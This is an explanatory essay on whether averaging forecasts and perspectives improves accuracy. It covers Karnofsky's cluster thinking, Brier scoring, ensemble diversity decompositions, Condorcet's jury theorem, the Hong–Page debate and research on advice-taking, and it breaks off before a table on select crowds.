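# Averaging forecasts and perspectives: the evidence from foxes, ensembles and model averaging, and whether it applies to AI strategy

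## The claim that cluster thinking resembles successful forecasting

Combining forecasts means merging several predictions of the same event or quantity into one, most simply by averaging them. Economists, meteorologists, epidemiologists and machine-learning engineers all do it, and many studies report that it improves accuracy. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) searched the Web of Science databases and found that 13.8% of forecasting papers from 2021 were about combinations.

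Some people draw a wider lesson from this record. If forecasters do better by combining many models, then anyone facing a hard decision should perhaps consult many perspectives and distrust any single chain of argument, however coherent. The lesson would matter a good deal for AI strategy, where the arguments are long and many choices can be made only once.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, preferred what he called cluster thinking partly because it resembles prediction methods that work. In a June 2014 blog post, GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he wrote that successful systems in finance, software and political forecasting generally combine several models and keep any one model, especially an uncertain one, from carrying too much weight when it contradicts the others. He relied on a passage by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who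 drew on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock's studies found that experts who draw on many ideas ("foxes") forecast better than experts who apply one big idea ("hedgehogs"). Silver reported a good deal of evidence that "aggregate or group forecasts are more accurate than individual ones", and Tetlock had told him that foxes often manage to do in their own heads what one would otherwise do with a group of hedgehogs. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner later wrote that foxes "aggregate", in a passage that Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster’s Toolbox* reprints.

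Karnofsky claims that successful forecasters both combine models and stop extreme ones from dominating. There is plenty of evidence for combining models, but much of it comes from plain averages, which don't limit how far one extreme model can move the result.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Sequence thinking means deciding by one explicit model or chain of argument and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means deciding by weighing the conclusions of several perspectives, with a limit on how much any uncertain one can count. A perspective can be a detailed model, a rule of thumb or a body of expert opinion. In the GiveWell post, a donor chooses between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and a charity whose research might improve the odds of eventual space colonization. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each and then reduces the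 estimates for various doubts. Two reductions of 50% leave a quarter of the vaccination charity's estimate. Successive reductions of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave one part in 8,000 of the space charity's estimate. The sequence thinker still chooses the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which it easily can be if it counts all future generations. The cluster thinker counts that result in the space charity's favour but gives it little weight because it rests on guesses. Expert opinion, organizational strength and the track record of similar charities all favour the vaccination charity, so the cluster thinker chooses it.

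Both donors considered the same facts and did the expected-value calculation, but they differ in how much a single large number can influence the decision. Karnofsky described uncertain perspectives as "sandboxed", meaning that a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Replying to readers later that month, he explained that a perspective's certainty limits its weight. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one can matter a lot if it concerns something very important, and a highly certain one can settle the question. The two styles therefore reach the same answer when a calculation is solid enough.

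He claimed that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguished from correct beliefs. A donor can choose vaccination without having settled how likely space colonization is. Forecasting research, by contrast, scores beliefs about events, and critics of the argument have pointed to this difference.

### How forecasters keep score

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. One day's weather cannot show whether 70% was right. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, an online guide by meteorologists, therefore recommends checking a set of such forecasts against what happened.

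The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all days, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

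Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared distances for every possible outcome, counting both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those now common for yes-or-no events. In his example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier wanted a score that nobody could improve by misreporting, and the squared distance has this property. On the 0-to-1 scale, someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21. Claiming certainty would worsen the expected score to 0.30.

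The score depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so rain should fall on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who forecasts 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days has perfect calibration but no discrimination. A forecaster who says 10% before every wet day and 5% before every dry one discriminates perfectly but has very poor calibration, which a user could correct by reading 10% as rain and 5% as dry. The Brier score can be split in a similar way, into a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for sorting the days into groups with different frequencies of rain, plus a term for how uncertain the weather was in the first place.

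Because of that last term, scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Rare events produce low scores even without skill. If something happens once in a hundred times, a person who says 1% every time scores about 0.01. Accurate forecasts can also be of little use. WMO's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps hardly anyone.

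Errors in forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, can come from bias or variance. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and variance is the scatter of forecasts around their own average. If inflation turns out to be 3%, forecasts of 1%, 3% and 5% have no bias but a large variance, while forecasts of 4.9%, 5% and 5.1% have a bias of two points and hardly any variance. Averaging the first group gives exactly 3%, but averaging doesn't help the second, because all three forecasts are too high by about two points.

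An ensemble is a set of predictors, called members, whose outputs are combined into one prediction. The members may be people, runs of a weather model or thousands of small statistical models.

### Better than which member?

Silver doesn't say here which individual forecasts the group beats. Suppose three people guess a quantity whose true value is 100, and their guesses are 99, 85 and 125. The average guess is 103, an error of 3. The individual errors are 1, 15 and 25, which average 13.7. The average guess is therefore much better than the typical member's, but worse than the best member's. Picking out the best member beforehand would require other information, such as how the three did on earlier questions.

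Most of the headline figures compare the average forecast with the typical individual one. *Combining forecasts* (2014) cites a review of thirty studies by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, in which the combined forecast had 12% less error than the typical one. Some gain of this kind is close to automatic, because if forecasters measure error by squared distance, the average forecast always has no more error than the individual forecasts have on average, however accurate they are. In the same review, combinations were often more accurate than even their best component, which is a much stronger result because it is not mathematically guaranteed.

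The best member in hindsight is a harder standard, and partly an unfair one, because with enough members one will come out on top by luck. In *To combine or not to combine*, Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) tested combinations on the 3,003 data series of the M3-competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. When they chose the winners after the fact, the best single methods did as well as the best combinations. Nobody can choose that way in practice, so they also applied a simple selection rule that did not use the later outcomes. The combinations chosen by this rule were significantly more accurate, and less variable, than the single methods it chose. They conclude that the advantage of combining is that it is less risky than relying on one method.

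A decision-maker needs to know whether the crowd's average beats forecasters they could have picked in advance, and that depends on how much past accuracy reveals about future accuracy. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes research by Jack Soll and his co-workers on economists' forecasts. The crowd's average beat an economist drawn at random, and larger crowds did better. But when the researchers ranked the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the ten best beat the whole crowd, and adding more people made the forecast worse. A forecasting contest with 508 participants, whose results Isegoria reprinted, shows much the same pattern. The simple average of the entries finished just below the 85th percentile, so roughly one in seven entrants did better. The combined forecast of the contest's 12 superforecasters, who had established records of accuracy,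 reached the 97th percentile.

Those smaller panels were still averages, so neither result favours trusting one person. But the results do show that an average can beat its typical member by a wide margin and still do worse than a choice that was available at the time. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because a sequence thinker acts on the model that looks best, not on one drawn at random. A finding that the crowd beats its typical member is therefore not evidence against that strategy. Evidence against it would have to show that people cannot identify the best model reliably enough to do better than averaging.

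### Limiting extreme verdicts

Cluster thinking also differs from plain averaging in its treatment of outliers. If five perspectives put the value of a project at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4.4 and the median, the middle value, is 3. If the last verdict rises from 10 to 1,000,000, the mean jumps to about 200,000 but the median stays at 3. The median treats an extreme claim much as the sandbox does, because making an already extreme verdict more extreme does not change the result. In an interview with Aviva Investors (2020), the superforecaster Warren Hatch welcomed wild forecasts from team members because they do not affect the median. A vote, in which each perspective counts only towards the option it favours, ignores magnitudes altogether. Trimming lies between the mean and the median. Darden, the business school of the University of Virginia, describes a method that removes the lowest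 and highest forecasters from a pool and averages the rest.

None of these procedures matches cluster thinking exactly, because they count every member equally and Karnofsky wants solid perspectives to count for more. His own formal sketch weights each model by how uncertain it is. In the simplest version that Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, gives, each model i assigns an action an expected value eᵢ with uncertainty uᵢ, the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the combined value is

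(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …).

If one model gives an estimate of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and another gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 100, their plain average is 505, while the formula gives about 10.1. But the formula sets no fixed ceiling. If the second estimate were 1,000,000 with the same uncertainty, the combined value would rise to about 110. Large claims lose influence only if the person weighing them also judges them to be more uncertain as they grow. In forecasting research, the weights are usually equal or based on a scored record, whereas here they come from a judgment about one's own models.

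Karnofsky offered the sketch as an illustration that might be badly flawed. He noted that his worked example used medians because the distributions he had chosen, in which extreme values are fairly common, produce unrealistically high means. The most optimistic of his three models, for example, had a median of 22,545 and a mean of about 156 billion. He said the means still followed the same qualitative pattern as the medians.

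Real experts also make errors this extreme. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* examined expert judgments that researchers had collected over decades in several fields and found that very large misses were common. Simulations in the same paper showed that averages of such numbers may never settle, because new outliers keep shifting them. That is a reason to be wary of the plain mean, but the paper concludes that combining point forecasts is unlikely to work well in such cases under any weighting method.

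The success of plain averaging therefore supports only the half of Karnofsky's claim about combining perspectives. Studies that compare the mean with the median or a trimmed mean on the same forecasts come closer to testing the other half, but their results conflict. Wang and colleagues list one study that found no significant difference between mean and median, one that favoured the mean and two that recommended the median. One of those two was Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the median of 787 guesses came within nine pounds of the truth. Trimmed means looked useful mainly when the individual forecasts varied widely.

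## Why an average beats its average member

Part of the gain from averaging is automatic. Under squared error, the error of the average forecast equals the members' average error minus their spread around the average. The spread cannot be negative, so the average forecast does at least as well as its members do on average. The gain is larger when the members' errors differ more.

### The ambiguity decomposition

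Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied this result to groups of neural networks. To derive it, call the members' forecasts q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, their mean q̄ and the outcome y. A member's distance from the outcome is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

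(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)²

Now average over all the members. The distances above the mean cancel the distances below it, so the middle term averages to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

Krogh and Vedelsby called the last term the ambiguity. Other writers call it diversity.

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The forecasts' squared distances from their mean of 0.5 are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.06. The mean's squared error is 0.25, which is 0.31 minus 0.06.

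The forecaster who said 0.8 scored 0.04, far better than the mean, and the one who said 0.5 did exactly as well as the mean. If the event had not happened, the three averages would have been the same, but the best forecaster would have been the one who said 0.2. The decomposition therefore compares the mean only with the average member, not with the best one. It also doesn't favour equal weighting, because the same algebra works for any positive weights that add up to one, as long as every average in the formula uses them.

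The spread doesn't depend on the outcome, so it can be calculated as soon as the forecasts are made. Krogh and Vedelsby could therefore measure the disagreement among their networks on data without known answers. They combined this measurement with tests on held-out data to estimate how accurate the ensemble would be on new cases.

Scott Page, a complex systems researcher at the University of Michigan, popularized the same identity as the diversity prediction theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that it is a case of Pythagoras' theorem in which the members' total squared error is the square of the longest side.

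Making forecasts more diverse can make their mean less accurate, although many people read the formula as a reason to seek diversity. The formula subtracts the spread from the average error, and changing a forecast usually changes both. If the forecaster who said 0.2 had said 0 instead, the spread would have risen from 0.06 to about 0.11, but the average error would have risen more, from 0.31 to 0.43, so the mean's error would have gone up from 0.25 to 0.32. In Romaniega's example with two forecasters, the spread more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, while the squared error of their mean grows from 0.0025 to 0.1056.

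Romaniega criticises Page for telling students in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. A large crowd error requires the average error to be much larger than the diversity, but the diversity can be any size. Romaniega adds that Page is clear about this elsewhere. Because the crowd's error can't exceed the average error, a big enough improvement in the members' accuracy must eventually reduce the crowd's error, whereas no increase in diversity guarantees this by itself.

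### What correlated errors cost

The decomposition applies to a single question after its answer is known. It doesn't show how much a forecaster can expect to gain by adding members. That depends on the members' bias and variance, and on how strongly their errors are correlated.

Naonori Ueda and Ryohei Nakano worked out the formula in 1996. As Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, present it, the expected squared error of the mean of n members is

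(bias of the mean)² + (average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance)

Covariance measures how far two members' forecasts stray from their usual level in the same direction at the same time. If all members have the same variance v, and every pair has the same error correlation r, then the covariance of each pair is r × v. The last two terms then simplify to

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With uncorrelated errors, r is 0 and the variance falls to v/n, so averaging ten members leaves a tenth of the variance of one. When errors are positively correlated, adding members cannot bring the variance below r × v, because (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows but r stays the same.

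With r = 0.5, the average of ten members has a variance of 0.55v, slightly more than the 0.5v for the average of two independent members. For some other cases, the table gives the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance.

| Error correlation | 10 members | 100 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
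| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten members to a hundred barely improves the average. Lowering the correlation among ten members from 0.5 to 0.1 nearly triples the number of independent members they are equivalent to. Correlations can also be negative, which means that two members tend to err on opposite sides and their average is more accurate than if their errors were independent.

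Averaging does not remove a shared bias. The two-point bias in the earlier inflation example adds 4 to the mean's expected squared error. If each forecaster's errors also have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other forecaster's, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 8 and the average of ten has 6.2. As more forecasters are added, the error approaches 6, three quarters of the original.

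Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how large this remaining error is. For members with the same bias, the expected spread is v × (1 − r) × (1 − 1/n), which includes only the part of the variance that they don't share. Ten members with a correlation of 0.9 have an expected spread of 0.09v, while the variance of their mean is 0.91v. They agree closely, but their mean is hardly more reliable than any one of them. Likewise, when several perspectives on a decision all rest on one premise, their agreement is no sign that the premise is right, and they will all be wrong together if it is wrong.

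Biases that differ can cancel. If one forecaster runs two points high and another runs two points low, their mean is unbiased. Wood and colleagues distinguish ensembles whose members all belong to one family, such as neural networks of the same design, from ensembles that mix different kinds of model. Members of a single family differ only by chance, for instance in the data they happened to learn from, so they share a bias and averaging does not change it. Mixing families with different biases reduces the bias below the members' average, but it may still exceed the bias of the best family. If one model runs two points high and the other runs one point high, their mean runs 1.5 points high.

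### Other ways of scoring

The mean forecast is guaranteed to do no worse than its members do on average under any convex loss function, not only squared error. A loss function is the rule that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two forecasts is never more than the average of their two penalties, and the same then holds for any number of forecasts. On a graph, a convex loss curves upwards like a bowl or runs straight.

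Squared error is convex. So are absolute error, which is the distance from the truth, and the logarithmic penalty (cross-entropy in machine learning), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A fixed penalty for guesses more than five units from the truth is not convex. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 100 and 120, one of them avoids the penalty, but their average of 110 does not. The same problem can arise with actions, when a compromise is worse than either of the options it lies between.

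Convexity ensures that an average does no worse than its average member, but it doesn't ensure that the benefit equals a spread measurable in advance. If two guesses are 85 and 99 and the truth is 92, each guess has an absolute error of seven and their mean is exactly right. If the truth is 100, the guesses are off by 15 and one, an average of eight, and their mean is also off by eight. The spread is the same in both cases, but under absolute error averaging helps only when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call bracketing.

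Wood and colleagues investigated which losses do allow a clean separation. They prove that for a broad range of them

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

with a further term for noise if the outcome itself is partly random. The bias here is the average of the members' own biases, unlike in Ueda and Nakano's formula, which uses the bias of the combined forecast. Any cancelling of opposite biases therefore shows up in the diversity term.

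The result holds for all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error, the logarithmic penalty and the Poisson loss that statisticians use for counts. Each measures the gap between a bowl-shaped curve and a straight line that touches it. *Combining Predictors*, a thesis that drew on joint work with Krogh, claims to prove exactly which error functions split up in this way, but Wood and colleagues still list the exact conditions as an open question.

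Their formula works only if the method of averaging matches the loss. The matching average is the value with the smallest average loss measured against the members. For squared error, that is the ordinary mean. For the Poisson loss, it is the geometric mean. For the logarithmic penalty, it is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability.

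Wood and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of 0.7 and 0.97, which have an ordinary mean of 0.835 and a matching average of about 0.90. If the event happens, the two forecasters' average logarithmic penalty is 0.194 and the matching average's is 0.109. If it doesn't, the penalties are 2.355 and 2.271. The gain is about 0.085 either way, so it depends only on how far the forecasts differ. The ordinary mean also never does worse than the average member, because the penalty is convex, but its gain depends on the outcome and is about 0.01 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't.

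Wood and colleagues need the matching average to separate diversity from the other terms. They don't claim that it is generally more accurate than the ordinary mean. In the example, it is more accurate if the event happens and less accurate if it doesn't.

They conclude that designers of ensembles should trade diversity off against bias and variance instead of maximising it. In their experiments, they enlarged an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the same housing data. The trees' average bias and average variance stayed constant, so all of the improvement came from diversity. But when all the members come from a single family of models, diversity can at most cancel their average variance. In the largest ensembles it had nearly done so, and almost all of the remaining error was bias.

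The results were different when they changed the members themselves. In a handwritten digit recognition test, they compared ensembles of small neural networks with ensembles of larger ones. The small networks were much more diverse, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensemble was more accurate. Among ensembles of one type of network that differed only in the number of members, diversity tracked the gain over the average member almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.99. Among ensembles of ten trees that differed in tree depth, the r² fell to about 0.59. Anyone who adds perspectives to a decision faces the same trade-off, since the perspectives that disagree most with the rest may disagree because they are poor.

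### Voting and Condorcet's theorem

When a question calls for a choice between answers, the usual score is 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the usual way to combine answers is a majority vote. 0/1 loss has no counterpart to the diversity term.

A majority vote can have a lower or higher error than its average voter, depending on the true answer. Suppose two of three voters say yes and one says no. If the answer is yes, a third of the voters are wrong but the majority is right, so voting lowers the error from 1/3 to 0. If the answer is no, two thirds are wrong and so is the majority, so voting raises the error by the same amount, from 2/3 to 1. Wood and colleagues prove that under any rule for combining the votes, the difference between the average voter's error and the group's depends on the true answer. They cite earlier work that called disagreement good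 diversity when it lowers the group's error and bad diversity when it raises it.

Voting has no guarantee on each question, so the case for it depends on how often the voters are right. The French mathematician Condorcet made that case in 1785 in what is now called his jury theorem. Suppose three people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. It is right 35.2% of the time with three voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

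Under squared error, an average of numbers can still be inaccurate, but it is never worse than its average member. A majority vote can be worse than its average voter, and adding voters then makes it worse still. To avoid this, voters must be right more than half the time on the kind of question being asked, not just in general. Even well-informed people may fall below half when a wrong answer is appealing.

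Independence matters as much here as it does for averages. Suppose all voters follow one shared source on half the questions and vote independently on the rest. The source and each independent voter are right 60% of the time. Three voters then reach the right answer 62.4% of the time instead of 64.8%. An unlimited number would reach it 80% of the time instead of 100%, because on half the questions the group is only as accurate as its source.

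Much as before, the group can do worse than its best member. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is better than the voters' average of 70% but worse than the first voter's 90%.

### Hong and Page on diversity and ability

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made a stronger claim, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". People often cite it together with the diversity prediction theorem, but Hong and Page's problem solvers work in relay rather than averaging their answers. As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains, one improves the solution as far as it can, another takes over from there, and the group stops when no member can find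 anything better.

Romaniega gives a small example of a relay with four possible solutions, a, b, c and d, in rising order of value. Solver 1 can get from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can get only from b to c. Averaged over all four starting points, solver 1 alone does better than solver 2 alone. But from a or b, solver 1 always ends at b, and so would ten copies of it. Working together, the two solvers reach d from any starting point.

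In Hong and Page's computer simulation, the possible solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value. Each solver searched for a better point by looking ahead by three different numbers of steps, from 1 to 20, in a fixed order. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of the ten best did worse than a team of ten chosen at random. Hong and Page explained that the best solvers tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

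They also proved a theorem, which assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that every solver sometimes misses the best solution, that from any other solution at least one solver can move to a new one, and that a single solver is best on average. It also assumes an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. Under these conditions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group made up of the best individuals in a much larger pool.

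In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both parts. She gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it, in which two points have the same value and solvers can move back and forth between them without ever improving. The gap is small, because the theorem holds if no two points have the same value.

Her more serious objection is that the corrected theorem has hardly any content. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will turn up the best solver at least fifty times, so the fifty best of those ten thousand are fifty copies of one solver. By assumption that solver sometimes fails, and its copies do no better. The "random" group therefore wins because it contains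 every solver, including the best, while the other group contains only copies of the best one. Page had offered hiring as an application, but real applicants have no clones, so an employer choosing among them learns nothing from this result.

This objection does not apply to the simulation, which has no clones. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two solvers by the number of positions in which their lists differed. Thompson argued that if diversity caused the random team's success, teams with the greatest possible diversity should do even better. She built several, and each did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

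Defenders of the result have answered her. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and says that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. It grants, however, that her discussion of randomness has considerable value. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the failure of her argument is a reason to be clearer about how to measure diversity. That is a fair reply to her test, because lists that differ in every position can still send solvers to many of the same points. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as maximally different but contain the same steps.

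Later modelling has narrowed the claim more than either side's arguments did. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the values of neighbouring points were. They found the result sensitive to this and advise against reading it too broadly. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives as a reason that the best search methods tend to be alike on all but the most rugged landscapes, where good and bad points lie close together. Random groups tend to cover more of the landscape than experts when it is rugged enough and there are many methods to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that they cannot show when diversity beats ability, though it accepts that diversity sometimes may.

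Romaniega also proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", within a similar framework. In this version, solvers can disagree, and a group stops when one member reverses another's step. The able group never makes a solution worse, but one member of the diverse group mistakes a worse solution for a better one at a single point, which is enough to make that group's expected score lower. Romaniega chose these assumptions as deliberately as Hong and Page chose theirs, so the theorem doesn't settle which group would do better in practice. It does show how much the original result depends on the assumption that every solver recognises an improvement on sight. Forecasters can't do this because they don't learn which forecast was better until the outcome is known.

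A modest point about choosing teams survives the debate. In comments on it, the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson says Hong and Page showed that it is not a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team. The same holds for averages, without the need for clones or a relay. If two unbiased forecasters each have a variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their mean is 0.95. Replacing one of them with a less accurate forecaster, whose variance is 1.5 but whose errors are independent of the other's, lowers the variance of the mean to 0.625. The replacement improves the average as long as the new forecaster's variance is below 2.8.

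## Choosing the best adviser or averaging several

Someone with two advisers can average their estimates or follow the adviser who seems better. Which method is more accurate depends partly on how often the two estimates bracket the truth, with one too high and the other too low. Suppose the true value is 100. If the advisers say 80 and 110, their errors are 20 and 10, an average of 15, but the mean of their estimates is 95, an error of 5. If they say 110 and 130, their errors are 10 and 30, an average of 20, and the mean of their estimates is 120, also an error of 20.

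Only the first pair brackets the truth. Its mean is also closer to the truth than the better adviser's estimate, which happens whenever the larger of two opposite errors is less than three times the smaller. Two independent advisers who are each equally likely to guess too high or too low will bracket the truth half the time. If each guesses too high 80% of the time, they will bracket it only 32% of the time.

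Many people don't expect averaging to help in this way. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) found that people in a range of tasks commonly made the mistake of believing that the average of two judges' estimates is no more accurate than the average judge. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about a committee of five people whose forecasts of attendance at film screenings miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. When asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults said 30, which is right only if the five never err in opposite directions.

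In a classroom exercise that Duke Fuqua describes, Soll asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit into a 1.5-litre bottle. The answer is $69. A randomly picked student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two students' guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30, so adding a second guess improves accuracy the most.

### When choosing wins

Soll and Larrick (2009) modelled when choosing one of two estimates beats averaging them. The answer depends on the chance of spotting the better judge, the gap in ability between the judges, and redundancy, meaning how much they rely on the same information. To their surprise, averaging was usually more effective.

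*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) analyses the case with the simplest arithmetic, in which the judges are unbiased and their errors are independent. If two judges' error variances are v₁ and v₂, the variance of their mean is (v₁ + v₂)/4. Variances of 1 and 2 give the mean a variance of 0.75, which is lower than either judge's, but variances of 1 and 5 give it a variance of 1.5, which is higher than the better judge's. Someone who knows for certain which judge is better should therefore choose that judge over the average only if the other's variance is more than three times as large.

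People are rarely that certain, and uncertainty strengthens the case for averaging. Suppose the variances are 1 and 5 and someone identifies the better judge 80% of the time. Choosing then gives an expected squared error of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, which is worse than the mean's 1.5 even though the judges differ greatly in ability. Choosing is more accurate only if that person is right more than 87.5% of the time. The case for choosing is stronger when the judges' errors are highly correlated. If the variances are 1 and 2 but the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the mean rises from 0.75 to about 1.32, so the better judge alone is more accurate. A bias that both judges share also strengthens the case for choosing, because averaging can't remove it.

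People can also give the two estimates unequal weights. If the variances are 1 and 3, the best weights are 75% and 25%, which give a variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for either averaging or choosing the better judge. Karnofsky's formula for combining models sets weights in the same way. The right weights never do worse than averaging or choosing, but finding them requires knowing how accurate each judge is. If both judges have a variance of 1 but one believes the other's is 3, that judge will give their own estimate a weight of 75%. The result has a variance of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for plain averaging and 1 for ignoring the other judge. Bednarik and Schultze conclude that weighting is better when people roughly know the difference in ability, and that averaging is better when the difference is small or hard to detect.

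### How people use advice

In the usual experiment on advice, participants make an estimate, see someone else's and then give a final answer. The weight on advice is how far they move toward the other estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says 100, sees 140 and settles on 112 has given the advice a weight of 30%. According to Mannes and colleagues, 30% is typical, although people who have no idea who is more accurate should move halfway.

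Moving 30% of the way every time would lose little accuracy. With two equally accurate and independent judges, the final answer would have a variance of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 times a single judge's, compared with 0.5 for a full average. But the typical figure of 30% is an average over different behaviours. In one of the experiments by Soll and Larrick, people kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10.0% of the time and moved roughly halfway only 17.5% of the time. Someone who ignores advice on 70% of questions and adopts it completely on the other 30% also moves 30% of the way on average. Each of their final answers is still one person's estimate, so they benefit from the second opinion only if they choose well between the two.

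People seem to use advice poorly largely because they already have an opinion of their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's opinions. Participants who could not form their own estimate first were more accurate than those who could. People also tend to discount opinions that lie far from their own. This resembles the limit that cluster thinking puts on extreme verdicts, but it discounts whatever is far from the person's own view, which may itself be the outlier.

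Agreement also misleads people. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, yet trust a consensus among opinions that are not independent, so they can be more confident in their less accurate judgments. Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei found a similar pattern when they assigned participants to four imaginary consultants with either similar or varied specialisms. Participants who saw only the consultants' expertise preferred the varied group, but those who saw only the predictions trusted consultants who agreed with one another.

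Advice seekers can create such agreement themselves. Soll, Larrick and Jessica Reif asked people to estimate the height of the Chicago Tribune building and then choose how to ask for a second opinion. Duke Fuqua reports that 40% chose a question that revealed their own estimate. Three quarters of those who wanted to look competent did so, compared with one quarter of those who wanted unbiased advice.

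### Averaging a select few

Mannes and colleagues tested a compromise between choosing one adviser and averaging all of them. The method, now known as a select crowd, is to rank the judges by past accuracy and average the estimates of only the best few. They compared it with the average of all the judges and with the single judge who had the best record, using only information available before each estimate.

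Past accuracy is a poor guide to who will forecast best next. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* found that the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people beat it on a typical question. But the crowd was more consistent than even the best individuals, who sometimes did badly.

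Mannes and colleagues used 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators from 1969 to 2009. The table shows the reduction in error compared with the average judge. The figures for select crowds are averages over crowds of two to ten people.

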